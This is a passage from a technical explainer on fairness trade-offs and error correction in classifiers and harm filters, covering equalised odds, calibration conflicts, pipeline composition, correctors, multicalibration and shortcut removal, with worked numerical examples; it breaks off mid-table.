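Suppose a filter recognises abuse of immigrants more easily than abuse of women. The table shows invented figures for the recall it can reach at four false-positive rates.

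| False-positive rate | Recall, abuse of immigrants | Recall, abuse of women |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 30% |
| 5% | 80% | 55% |
| 10% | 90% | 70% |
| 20% | 96% | 90% |

With a separate threshold for each group, the developer can equalise either the share of abuse caught or the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged. The filter catches 90% of the abuse of each group if it wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages about immigrants and 20% of those about women. If it wrongly flags 10% for both groups, it catches 90% of the abuse of immigrants but only 70% of the abuse of women. No pair of thresholds equalises both rates, because the filter catches a smaller share of the abuse of women whenever it wrongly flags the same share of harmless messages about each group.

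The developer can't raise recall for women without a better filter or more false flags. Matching recall between the groups while keeping both false-positive rates at 10% therefore means making the filter worse for immigrants. The system could use the score for three-quarters of the messages about immigrants and flag a random tenth of the rest. Recall for immigrants is then 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%, and the false-positive rate stays at 10%. The filter now misses 30% of the abuse of immigrants instead of 10%, and it catches no more of the abuse of women than before.

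Hardt and colleagues set two thresholds for a group where needed and randomise only the decisions between them. The system flags everyone above the upper threshold and no one below the lower one. Two people in the same group with the same score can therefore get different decisions. At each false-positive rate, the highest recall that all groups can share is the highest achievable for the worst-served group.

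Hardt and colleagues defend this downside as an incentive, because an organisation whose results depend on its worst-served group has a reason to collect better data about that group. They recommend the adjustment only when better data is no longer an option. The incentive is strongest when the organisation loses money, but in the abuse example most of the downside falls on immigrants.

Hardt and colleagues estimated what equalising errors would cost a hypothetical lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 that covered four racial groups. They assumed the lender profits from a borrower only if the chance of repayment is above 82%. One of the rules they tried, equal opportunity, equalises only the share of reliable borrowers in each group who get loans, and it does so without randomising any decisions.

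| Lending rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everybody, reliable Black borrowers were much less likely to get loans than reliable white or Asian borrowers. Equalised odds removed this gap, but compared with equal opportunity, it cost the lender more than twice as much and made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers in every group.

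The method requires a record of each person's group when the system makes its decision. A chatbot usually has no record of a user's race or first language, and guessing these from the user's writing would add errors.

Equal error rates also don't prove that a system is fair. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with identical statistics for score, group and outcome. In one, the score depends partly on group membership, as in racial profiling. In the other, it depends only on something like income, which predicts repayment directly but differs between groups. An auditor with only these statistics could not tell the two cases apart.

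### Why equal precision can force unequal error rates

People may also want equal precision, so that a flag means the same thing in every group. With p for the base rate, rearranging the precision formula from the first section gives

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall.

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false-positive rates must also differ. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people.

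| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Deserve a flag | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (80% recall) | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged (80% precision) | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

Suppose the developer equalises the error rates by raising group B's false-positive rate to 20%. Group B then has 160 wrong flags and 160 correct ones, so its precision falls to 50%.

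In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, of bias because it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an imperfect tool generally can't meet both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, similarly proved that a score calibrated within each group can't, in general, also have equal error rates.

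The conflict affects harm filters too. When harmful requests are rare, the false-positive rate in the formula is almost proportional to the base rate. If one group sends harmful requests twice as often as another, a filter with equal precision and recall for both would wrongly flag about twice the share of the first group's harmless requests.

A developer can't rely on calibration to equalise errors. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) used synthetic patient records for 16 diseases, with three runs per disease. For each run, they measured the gaps between insurance groups in recall and false-positive rate, and used the larger of the two. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group narrowed this gap in 19 of the 48 runs and widened it in 28. Adding group-specific thresholds narrowed it in all 48, by 28.5 percentage points on average. Because the patients were simulated, the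 size of the improvement is weak evidence of what would happen in real hospitals.

The formula treats base rates as fixed, but people may change their behaviour in response to a system. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, use this to equalise both error rates and precision. Their method first equalises the error rates by randomly changing some decisions. It then adjusts the consequences, such as the size of a fine, until both groups follow the rules equally often. This makes the base rates equal, so precision is equal too. The drawback is that the same decision may carry a larger fine for one group than for the other, although Penn and Patty show that this isn't always necessary.

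### Adjusting the outputs or retraining the model

A developer who controls the model could instead train it to have equal error rates from the start. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, showed that adjusting the outputs afterwards can work much worse.

In their example, adapted here to loans, half of all applicants will repay. An applicant's group predicts repayment correctly 95% of the time and a savings record 90% of the time, with independent errors. A model that only has to give the most accurate yes-or-no answers will follow the group whenever the two disagree, so it will approve everyone in one group and reject everyone in the other.

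An adjustment that receives only these answers and the applicant's group cannot distinguish between two members of the same group. To equalise the error rates, it has to give everybody the same chance of a loan, which makes it wrong half the time. A model that used only the savings record would be wrong 10% of the time and have the same error rates in both groups.

The adjustment fails because the yes-or-no answers contain no information about savings, whereas accurate probabilities would preserve that information. In the favoured group, applicants with a good savings record have about a 99% chance of repaying, compared with 68% for those without one. In the other group, the figures are 32% and 1%. A developer who set the thresholds at 80% for the favoured group and 20% for the other would approve exactly the applicants with good savings records.

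Hardt and colleagues had already proved that adjustment works well when the scores are close to the true probabilities. Let d be the largest difference, over all groups, outcomes and thresholds, between how often the model's score exceeds the threshold and how often the true probability does. The adjusted system's expected loss is then at most 2√2 × d above that of the best system with equalised odds. If d is 0.01 and the loss is the share of wrong decisions, the difference in loss is at most about 2.8 percentage points.

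Woodworth and colleagues replied that real models learn from limited data and may be too simple to produce such scores. In their example, a model limited to one feature will use group membership, even if it outputs probabilities. They therefore recommend including the fairness condition in training and then using fresh data to correct any remaining gap.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested how much this matters in practice by training about 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly to predict outcomes such as income and employment from American census surveys. Some were ordinary models, and others used methods that change the training data or the training process to make the model fairer.

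Earlier comparisons were often unfair to output adjustment. Researchers required it to equalise error rates exactly but allowed a small gap for other methods, and they sometimes applied it to a weaker model. Cruz and Hardt compared the methods at the same permitted gap. They also tested how good each fairness-trained model's underlying scores were by "unprocessing" it, which means resetting its group thresholds to maximise accuracy without regard to fairness.

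In every test, the single model with the most accurate scores could match or beat all the others at every permitted gap in error rates between groups, once its thresholds were adjusted. Allowing a small gap could also remove the need for random decisions, and in one example 5 percentage points was enough.

Fairness training was still sometimes useful. In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate underlying scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing may be one reason, since some of these methods take much longer to train, including one that took about ten times as long as the ordinary model.

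All of this data was tabular, and standard models probably produce close to the best possible scores on such data. The result may not hold for guard models that read text. Overconfident scores would not matter much, because the developer can move the threshold. A guard that often scores harmless messages in dialect above abusive ones is much harder to correct, because moving the threshold does not change the order of the scores.

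*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to decisions with more than two possible answers. The researchers developed one method that acts during training and another that adjusts the outputs. They proved that, with enough data and good enough estimates, both approach the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Neither method needs a record of the person's group when it makes a decision.

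Combining the two methods helped little. On two datasets, Zhang and colleagues first trained the model to make error rates more equal and then adjusted its outputs. The results usually fell between those of the two methods used alone.

### Six adjustments to a student warning system

Colleges often buy software that predicts which students will not finish their programmes, so that advisers can offer help. The contract may give the college the scores but no access to the model. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, examined how much fairness a college can achieve with only the scores. They trained a substitute for the commercial model on 15 years of records from a college in Ontario, then tested six adjustment methods that leave the model unchanged on 42,138 students.

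Here a flag means the system predicts that a student will struggle. A false flag takes up an adviser's time and may stigmatise the student, while a student the system misses is not offered help. The table shows the results of two methods.

| Method | Successful students wrongly flagged | Struggling students missed |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | Women 3.4%, men 6.9% | Women 56.1%, men 40.6% |
| Change selected predictions to limit the gap in false flags | Women 0.2%, men 0.5% | Women 83.7%, men 73.4% |
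| Flag about half of every group | Women 40.7%, men 36.5% | Women 12.1%, men 11.8% |

The method in the middle row almost eliminated the gap in false flags by flagging hardly anyone, so most struggling students would have received no offer of help. The gap between men and women was already within the method's 5-point limit. However, the original system wrongly flagged a third of the successful students whose gender was non-binary or unrecorded. Only 42 students in the test were in this group, but the method seems to have changed 4,842 predictions largely to bring the group within the limit.

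The last method equalised flag rates by flagging about half of all students. The college's advisers could probably handle only 8% to 25%.

Two other methods widened the gap they were meant to close because McConvey and colleagues had set them up to treat the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smallest group at the college, but the system already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. One of the methods changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised the share of struggling international students the system missed from 56.3% to 77.3%.

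McConvey and colleagues then set both methods to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate. One method narrowed the gap in predicted success from 16.1 to 8.6 points, but raised the share of struggling domestic students the system missed from 43.8% to 49.9%. The other changed nothing, because it was designed for cases where the disadvantaged group is a minority.

McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that make dashboard metrics converge while groups' actual burdens stay the same or get worse. Their results don't contradict those of Cruz and Hardt, who searched for the best thresholds for large groups. McConvey and colleagues tested six methods, none of which was the one Hardt and colleagues proposed, and had to adapt some to work without access to the model. The test also covered only one college and used a substitute model whose predictions may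 differ from the commercial system's. It is better evidence of how such methods can go wrong when a college uses them than of what the best adjustment could achieve.

All six methods also handled one attribute at a time, so they could equalise errors by gender and by age but still make more errors for older women. Multicalibration is meant to address this by calibrating scores across many overlapping groups.

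### Do fair stages make a fair pipeline?

Equalising the errors of each layer doesn't necessarily equalise the errors of the whole system. Suppose an employer hires only applicants who pass two tests, and each test passes half of the qualified applicants in each group. In group A, the same qualified applicants pass both tests, but in group B, those who pass one test fail the other. The employer therefore hires half of the qualified applicants in group A and none in group B. An auditor who checked each test on all the applicants would find no difference between the groups.

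The auditor would find the problem by checking the second test only on people who passed the first. Among qualified applicants in each group,

final pass rate = share who pass the first test × share of those who also pass the second.

The final rate is 50% × 100% for group A and 50% × 0% for group B. If both factors are equal between the groups, the final rates must be equal too.

Two harm filters can each have equal miss rates across groups and still produce unequal miss rates when combined. Suppose each filter misses 10% of the abuse aimed at each group, and the system blocks whatever either one flags. If their misses are independent for abuse of immigrants but have a correlation of 0.5 for abuse of women, the system misses 1% of the abuse of immigrants and 5.5% of the abuse of women. Adjusting each filter separately to equalise its miss rates can't reveal this gap, because those rates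 are already equal.

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) shows how unequal pass rates combine across stages. If the first stage passes qualified members of one group at 1 + ε times the other group's rate, and the second at 1 + δ times, the ratio of the final rates is (1 + ε)(1 + δ). Small gaps can therefore become large ones. If each of five stages passes one group at 90% of the other's rate, that group's final rate is only 59% of the other's.

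Under the formula, one stage can also compensate for another. Bower and colleagues imagine a company that interviews 20 of 100 applicants and hires two. Ninety applicants are from a majority group and 10 are from a minority, and both groups are equally likely to be qualified. With equal treatment, the company hires 0.2 minority applicants on average. Favouring minority applicants by a factor of three at either the interview or the hiring stage raises the average to 0.5. But if only one minority applicant gets an interview, the company can hire at most one minority applicant, however much it favours that group when hiring.

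The multiplication works only if the first stage is also fair to people who are qualified for the final outcome, and its designers may have had a different goal. Suppose a résumé screen passes 80% of good résumés from both groups and rejects all the others. If 90% of the qualified applicants in one group have good résumés but only 60% in the other do, perhaps because the rest were never taught how to write one, then 72% of the first group's qualified applicants reach the interview and 48% of the second's. The screen therefore favours qualified applicants from the first group, even though it treats good résumés from both groups equally. OpenAI's two-tier monitor could have a similar problem if its topic classifier recognises biology equally well in two languages but recognises dangerous biology better in one of them.

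Layers with different purposes can also interfere with each other. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, mostly study individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. They consider an employer and a seller of household goods who bid for the only advert slot on a website. Suppose the employer bids for two equally qualified people 60% of the time, while the seller bids for the first 50% of the time and the second 10%. If the seller wins whenever both bid, the first person gets the job advert 30% of the time and the second 54%, although the employer treated them identically.

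Dwork and Ilvento proved that no rule for settling such contests can prevent the problem for every pair of fair bidders. They propose choosing one advertiser at random before considering the user, then letting only that advertiser decide whether to show its advert. If each advertiser is equally likely to be chosen, both people get the job advert 30% of the time, but the space is sometimes left empty. Dwork and Ilvento also showed that unfair parts can combine into a fair system. Testing the parts separately is therefore not enough to establish whether the whole system is fair.

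A later stage may also judge people by comparing them with whoever else got through. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020), Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan describe a company that selects a team and later promotes its best performer. The company may give similar candidates the same chance of joining a team and always promote the strongest member. But if it usually pairs minority employees with a more experienced colleague, perhaps to give them a mentor, they will rarely be the strongest. Dwork and colleagues showed that the resulting unfairness can be arbitrarily large with only two stages. Something similar could happen if human moderators had time to review only the highest-scoring flags each day, because a user's chance of review would depend on who else the filter had flagged.

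Designing the whole pipeline together would prevent this, but the company would then have to redesign team selection whenever it changed how it promotes people. Dwork and colleagues instead design the selection stage to work with a range of promotion rules. The company decides in advance which kinds of rule it might use, then gives similar candidates similar chances of joining each kind of team. It can later switch to any rule within that range and still treat similar people similarly.

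## How far can errors be removed one patch at a time?

Redesigning a whole pipeline is slow, so a developer who learns of a mistake will usually look for a smaller fix. One such fix is a patch, which corrects a single identified set of cases. A developer who keeps adding patches needs to know whether each one will leave correct decisions unchanged, and whether the process ever ends.

Two bodies of theory support removing errors one patch at a time. In the first, Alexander Gorban, Ivan Tyukin and colleagues leave the model unchanged and add a corrector, a small device that detects decisions likely to be wrong and rejects or changes them. The second, multicalibration, adjusts a model's scores for one group at a time.

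### Cutting off an error with a flat boundary

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers. If the list has 50 numbers, each input is a point in 50-dimensional space. A linear rule, like the linear probes described earlier, compares a weighted sum of these numbers with a threshold, which draws a flat boundary through that space. A corrector that uses such a rule works if the error is on one side of the boundary and all the correct cases are on the other.

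In two or three dimensions this is often impossible, because correct cases surround the error. In high dimensions it is usually easy, as Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, proved. Suppose M correct cases and one error are independent random points, spread evenly through an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. For any ε between 0 and 1, the chance that a flat boundary separates the error from all M correct cases is at least

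(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) × (1 − ρⁿ/2)^M, where ρ = √(1 − (1 − ε)²).

The first factor is the chance that the error lies within ε of the ball's surface. With 50 dimensions and ε = 0.2, this is 99.999%, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. A flat cut at distance 0.8 from the centre slices off a cap that contains the error. The cap holds at most 0.6⁵⁰/2 of the ball's volume, or about four parts in a trillion, so out of a billion correct cases, an average of 0.004 would fall in it. The chance that the cut separates the error from all the correct cases is therefore about 99.6%. In three dimensions, the same cap could hold up to 11% of the points.

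Real data doesn't fill a ball evenly, but the theorems in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) don't require it to. They allow some regions to be much denser than others, as long as no tiny region holds a large share of the probability, and the points can come from different distributions. The theorems may not apply if an error sits in a tight clump of correct cases. For example, a filter might have correctly flagged hundreds of harmful questions about snake venom that are nearly identical to a harmless one it flagged by mistake.

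The dimensions also have to be distinct, so two numbers that always rise and fall together count as one. In *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning*, Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021) calculated how many cases a simple explicit rule can separate from a random error with 99% probability, if the error is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. In 20 dimensions the guarantee covers only 121 cases, but in 100 dimensions it covers more than 10¹⁸.

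All these theorems are about separating a recorded error from recorded correct cases. They don't show that the same boundary will catch the next error, and a boundary that isolates exactly one point may catch nothing else.

### Correcting a pedestrian detector

In 2016, Gorban and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that detects pedestrians. They had trained it on 114,000 pictures of pedestrians and 375,000 of other things. It made no mistakes on those pictures, but on new ones it sometimes detected pedestrians where there were none.

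The simplest linear rule removed any one false alarm but also rejected about 2% of the 114,000 pedestrians, because the data varied much more in some directions than in others. After the researchers rescaled the data to correct this, a single rule removed one false alarm without rejecting any pedestrians. It could also remove 25 at once, but only with more than 87 dimensions. With 50 dimensions, it no longer perfectly separated the false alarms from the pedestrians.

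They then tested correctors on street videos. They found the boundary for each of the two correctors in the table with a support vector machine, a standard method that searches for a good boundary instead of calculating it in one step.

| Video | False alarms before | False alarms after | Pedestrians detected before | Pedestrians detected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 31 | 0 | 490 | 489 |
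| Linthescher | 9 | 0 | 4,288 | 4,170 |

The first result is very good. In the second, the corrector lost 118 real pedestrians to remove nine false alarms, which is a very bad trade for a car. The researchers also trained a new corrector for each video, so the zeros are weak evidence of how a corrector would perform on unfamiliar footage. On a third video, from Nottingham, a corrector removed 13 false alarms without losing any pedestrians, but it lost more pedestrians as it had to remove more false alarms.

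### Chaining correctors

A developer can treat the model and its first corrector as a new system, then correct that system too. Gorban and colleagues proposed such chains in 2018. If each corrector has at least a 99.6% chance of separating its error cleanly, ten correctors have at least a 96% chance of all succeeding, because their individual chances of failure add up to at most 4%.

The chain rejects a decision if any of its correctors does, so it follows the "any" rule for combining filters. If each of 100 correctors wrongly rejected 0.1% of correct decisions, the chain could reject up to 10% of them.

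One corrector can instead handle several errors, and Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems*, worked out when this is likely to succeed. Suppose each of the n numbers that describe a case is random, independent of the others and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The bound on the chance that a rule for k errors also catches one of M correct cases is then

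M × exp(−n(1 − ε + β(k − 1))² / (18k²)).

Here ε is a margin that the developer chooses, and β measures how similar the errors are. If the errors have nothing in common, β is 0 and the exponent falls as 1/k², so a rule for five errors needs 25 times as many dimensions as a rule for one. If the errors are similar enough for β to equal 1 − ε, k cancels out and a rule for five errors needs no more dimensions than a rule for one.

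In 2021, Gorban and colleagues sorted a system's errors into clusters and gave each cluster its own corrector. A "dispatcher" sends each new case to the corrector for the nearest cluster. They tested this on a network that sorted small pictures into nine classes with 73% accuracy. Ten correctors caught about 70% of its errors and accepted about 70% of its right answers. Out of 100 pictures, such a system would reject more right answers than wrong ones, 22 of the 73 right and 19 of the 27 wrong. Accuracy on the remaining 59 would be about 86%.

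Correctors are quick to build. In a related test, the researchers taught the network a tenth class in 1.3 seconds on a laptop that had needed about ten hours to train the original network. However, they warn that corrections build up like technical debt, because each one may reduce the chance that the next will succeed. They suggest eventually retraining the model on data labelled by the corrected system.

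### A guarantee that doesn't need high dimensions

A developer rarely knows how real data is distributed or how many dimensions it effectively has. Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, avoid both questions. Their corrector only accepts or rejects a classifier's decision, and they set it up separately for each label that the classifier can give:

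1. Collect decisions in which the classifier gave that label, and record which were wrong.
2. Use a scoring rule, chosen without looking at these records, to reduce each case to one number. A low number should mean that the decision is suspicious.
3. Set the threshold so that a chosen share Δ of the recorded errors, such as 90%, falls at or below it.
4. From then on, reject any decision that scores at or below the threshold and accept the rest.

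The guarantees come from a standard result on how far a random sample can mislead. With m recorded errors, the chance that the sample misstates the share of errors below any threshold by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2mε²). The probability that the corrector rejects a new wrong decision is therefore at least

(Δ − ε) × (1 − 2exp(−2mε²)),

for whichever ε makes this largest. With 90% as the target and 100 recorded errors, the best ε is about 0.15. The sample is then misleading by more than that at most 2.2% of the time, so the guarantee is 0.75 × 0.978, or about 73%.

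| Recorded errors | Guaranteed rejection of new errors, with a 90% target |
|---|---|
| 25 | 60% |
| 100 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 88% |

The second guarantee is about right decisions. If a share q of N recorded right decisions falls at or below the threshold, the corrector accepts a new right decision with a probability of at least

1 − q − ε − 2exp(−2Nε²),

again for the best ε. If the threshold would reject 5% of 1,000 recorded right decisions, the corrector will accept at least 89% of new ones. The developer can calculate the first guarantee before building anything, but the second depends on q, which measures how well the scoring rule separates right decisions from wrong ones. With a useless rule, the corrector would still reject most errors, but only by rejecting nearly everything.

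Tyukin and colleagues applied a corrector to a network that identifies types of Roman pottery from photographs of broken pieces. On its own, the network was right on about 42% of 887 test images. The corrector rejected 730 of its decisions, and 69% of the 157 it accepted were right. It rejected about 90% of the wrong decisions, as intended, but also about 70% of the right ones. That might be acceptable for an archaeologist who can examine the rejected pieces, but not for most products.

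For two of the five pottery types, the corrector also let through more errors than the guarantee allows. In the worse case, it accepted 11 of 15 wrong decisions, or 73%, when the limit was 46%. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small numbers, though a result this bad would occur about 3% of the time if the true rate were at the limit. Another possible cause is that they built the scoring rule from the same records that set the threshold, because they had too little data to keep a separate set. This breaks one of the theorem's conditions.

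### Patching scores one group at a time

A corrector makes a yes-or-no decision about each case. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead corrects the scores a system uses to make its decisions. It requires the scores to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap.

The usual method looks for a cell whose score is badly off, where a cell is all the cases in one group that currently have the same score. For example, if only 60% of the medical answers scored 0.8 are right, the method changes their score to 0.6. It repeats this until no cell on the list is far off.

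It is easy to prove that this process ends. Let Y be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a cell contains a share s of all cases, its current score is v, and a share u of its answers are right. If the method gives the whole cell a score of c, the average squared error in the cell is

E[(c − Y)²] = (c − u)² + u(1 − u).

To see why, write c − Y as (c − u) + (u − Y) and square it. The cross term, 2(c − u)(u − Y), averages zero because u is the average of Y, and the average of (u − Y)² is u(1 − u). Changing the score from v to u therefore removes (v − u)² from the cell's error. Nothing changes outside the cell, so the error over all cases falls by exactly

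s × (v − u)².

A patch to a cell with 10% of the cases and a gap of 0.2 lowers the average squared error by 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. This error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 250 patches of that size. A later patch may disturb an earlier one, but every patch lowers the average squared error.

Patching stops while the error is still well above zero, because the term u(1 − u) remains. If 60% of the answers in a cell are right and all of them score 0.6, the scores are calibrated but the squared error is still 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The wrong answers have the same score as the right ones, so only a new group that splits the cell can reduce the error further.

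### Where useful groups come from

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) looked for such groups in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B questions from four benchmarks, then asked it whether each answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "True" as the initial score. One set of groups was based on topic, and the other on a second model's answers to ten yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or treated several answers as plausible.

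Correcting scores by topic still left errors that canceled out in the average. Among computer security answers with a corrected score between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right. But when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the others. Giving these two groups separate scores would cut the squared error for these answers from about 0.19 to 0.15.

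The table shows the squared error on questions that the researchers had kept aside for testing.

| Scores | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One correction for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Patched by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Patched by topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

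Adding the reasoning groups lowered the error by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topics alone. The first and simplest step, which ignored groups, produced 65% to 86% of the total improvement. The patches gave the developer a better basis for deciding which answers to withhold or mark as doubtful, but they did not make Qwen3 answer more questions correctly.

Developers can also ask outsiders to find the groups. In 2022, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth proposed bias bounties, modelled on the rewards that software companies pay people who report security flaws. An entrant submits a rule that picks out a group, along with a model that the entrant claims does better on that group than the current system. The organisers test the claim on data the entrant hasn't seen. If it holds, the system uses the new model for that group and the old one for everyone else.

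This process ends for much the same reason. If a group makes up 5% of cases and the new model cuts its error rate from 30% to 20%, the overall error rate falls by half a percentage point. An organiser who accepts only improvements of at least that size can accept no more than 200. When entries stop coming, either the system is about as good as it can be or nobody has found its remaining weaknesses, and the organiser can't tell which.

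A bounty could be a good way to fix filters that wrongly flag harmless messages in African American English. People who write in the dialect notice the problem long before it appears in an overall error rate. But they would still need to supply a rule that recognises the dialect and a classifier that makes fewer errors on it, which is much harder than complaining.

### Labels, stability and errors that nobody reports

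Correctors and multicalibration both need fresh cases with known correct answers. If a cell contains 100 of 1,000 labelled cases, the standard error of its average is at most 0.05, so a gap of 0.2 is very probably real. If it contains only 10, the standard error can be as high as 0.16, and the same gap may be due to chance. A developer who tests hundreds of possible patches on the same data will find some that seem to help only by luck.

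A harm filter's false flags are much easier to collect than its misses. The single filter in the running example flags 10,089 requests in a million, of which 9,999 are harmless, so a reviewer who reads about 101 flagged requests will find 100 false flags. The filter also misses ten harmful requests in a million. To find 100 misses in a random sample, reviewers would have to read about 9.9 million requests that the filter had passed. They could search only the most suspicious ones, but that sample would no longer represent ordinary misses and the 73% guarantee would not apply.

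To correct the false flags, the developer also needs examples of correct flags to check that the corrector leaves them unchanged. Collecting 100 correct flags would take about 11,200 reviews.

Both theories also assume that future cases will resemble the labelled ones. The separation theorems allow some variation, but Gorban and colleagues themselves call a fixed distribution a very strong assumption for real life. Fedorova and colleagues tested patches on different datasets from the ones they were fitted to. Qwen3 was right on 21% of the PopQA questions and 83% of the MMLU questions. Topic patches fitted to PopQA raised its squared error on MMLU from 0.233 without correction to 0.432. Patches that also used the reasoning transferred better, beating the uncorrected scores in 11 of 12 such tests. The exception was again the move from PopQA to MMLU.

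Finally, someone or something has to recognise the errors. The corrector papers leave this to human inspectors, other AI systems or signs of failure in the outside world. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that a more sophisticated language model could supply missing labels, but warn that its judgement may differ from people's. If that model shares some of the first one's mistakes, as language models often do, it will label those mistakes as correct, and the patches will raise the scores of the wrong answers.

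## When does fixing one fault create or hide another?

The proof that patches steadily lower error assumes that each patch changes nothing outside its own cell. Most fixes have wider effects. Training a classifier to ignore one misleading cue can make it rely more on another. A fix can also remove only the bias that the developer measures, or do damage that appears only after many similar fixes.

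### Two misleading cues in one picture

An image classifier may learn a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right label in the training data but not elsewhere. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the training data contains two shortcuts. They built a dataset called UrbanCars, in which the task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background with another object beside it. In training, 95% of the city cars had a city background, such as an alley, and 95% had a city object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars had country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows, just as often. A classifier could therefore do well in training without using the car at all.

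Li and colleagues tried several known remedies, including one that discards training pictures until a chosen cue no longer predicts the label. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on the usual mix of pictures and on pictures where one or both cues point to the wrong label.

| Classifier | Usual mix | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
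| Objects balanced | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Backgrounds balanced | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Balancing the objects solved the problem of misleading objects, but accuracy on pictures with a misleading background fell from 82.3% to 32.9%. The objects had helped with those pictures. For example, a fire hydrant beside a city car on a forest road was evidence for the right answer. Without that evidence, the background usually determined the answer.

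Li and colleagues designed Last Layer Ensemble, which did much better. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of edited picture, such as pictures with swapped backgrounds, and another classifier estimates how much weight each layer should get for a new picture. To use the method, the developer has to know in advance which kinds of cue are misleading.

A similar effect appeared in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, so adding a watermark to a test picture makes classifiers more likely to label it a carton. Li and colleagues retrained a classifier's last layer on pictures repainted in other textures, which made it less dependent on texture. However, adding the watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 percentage points, compared with 30 before retraining. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons,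 so this is a difference of three pictures and much weaker evidence than the result for cars.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) worked out when such a fix backfires in a simple linear model. Each cue adds its strength to a total if it points to the right label and subtracts it if it points to the wrong one. The answer is right if the total is above zero. Suppose the car's shape has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the object 1.5.

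| Cues in use | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Shape and background | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Shape and object | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing the object makes the classifier wrong whenever the background misleads, including cases it used to get right because the object pointed to the correct answer. But the lowest total rises from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proved that in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy in the worst-served group, though it can in others. Removing only the background is enough here, because the shape outweighs the object.

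Alavi also tested this on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, with a watermark as the second shortcut. Training the classifier to ignore the background lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. The same training raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, and training the classifier to ignore both cues raised that figure to 98.2%.

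The remedy trains the classifier on edited pictures, so it depends on the edits being correct. When the remedy covered only the background, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4% after 5% of the edits replaced the bird with one of the other kind but kept the old label. A classifier trained to ignore both cues tolerated more bad edits.

### Abstaining can widen a gap

A system that withholds uncertain answers can also move its errors from one group to another. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five datasets of pictures and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). On all five, average accuracy rose as the classifiers abstained more, but the worst-served group gained less than the others or lost accuracy.

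An invented example with 1,000 cases shows how this can happen.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
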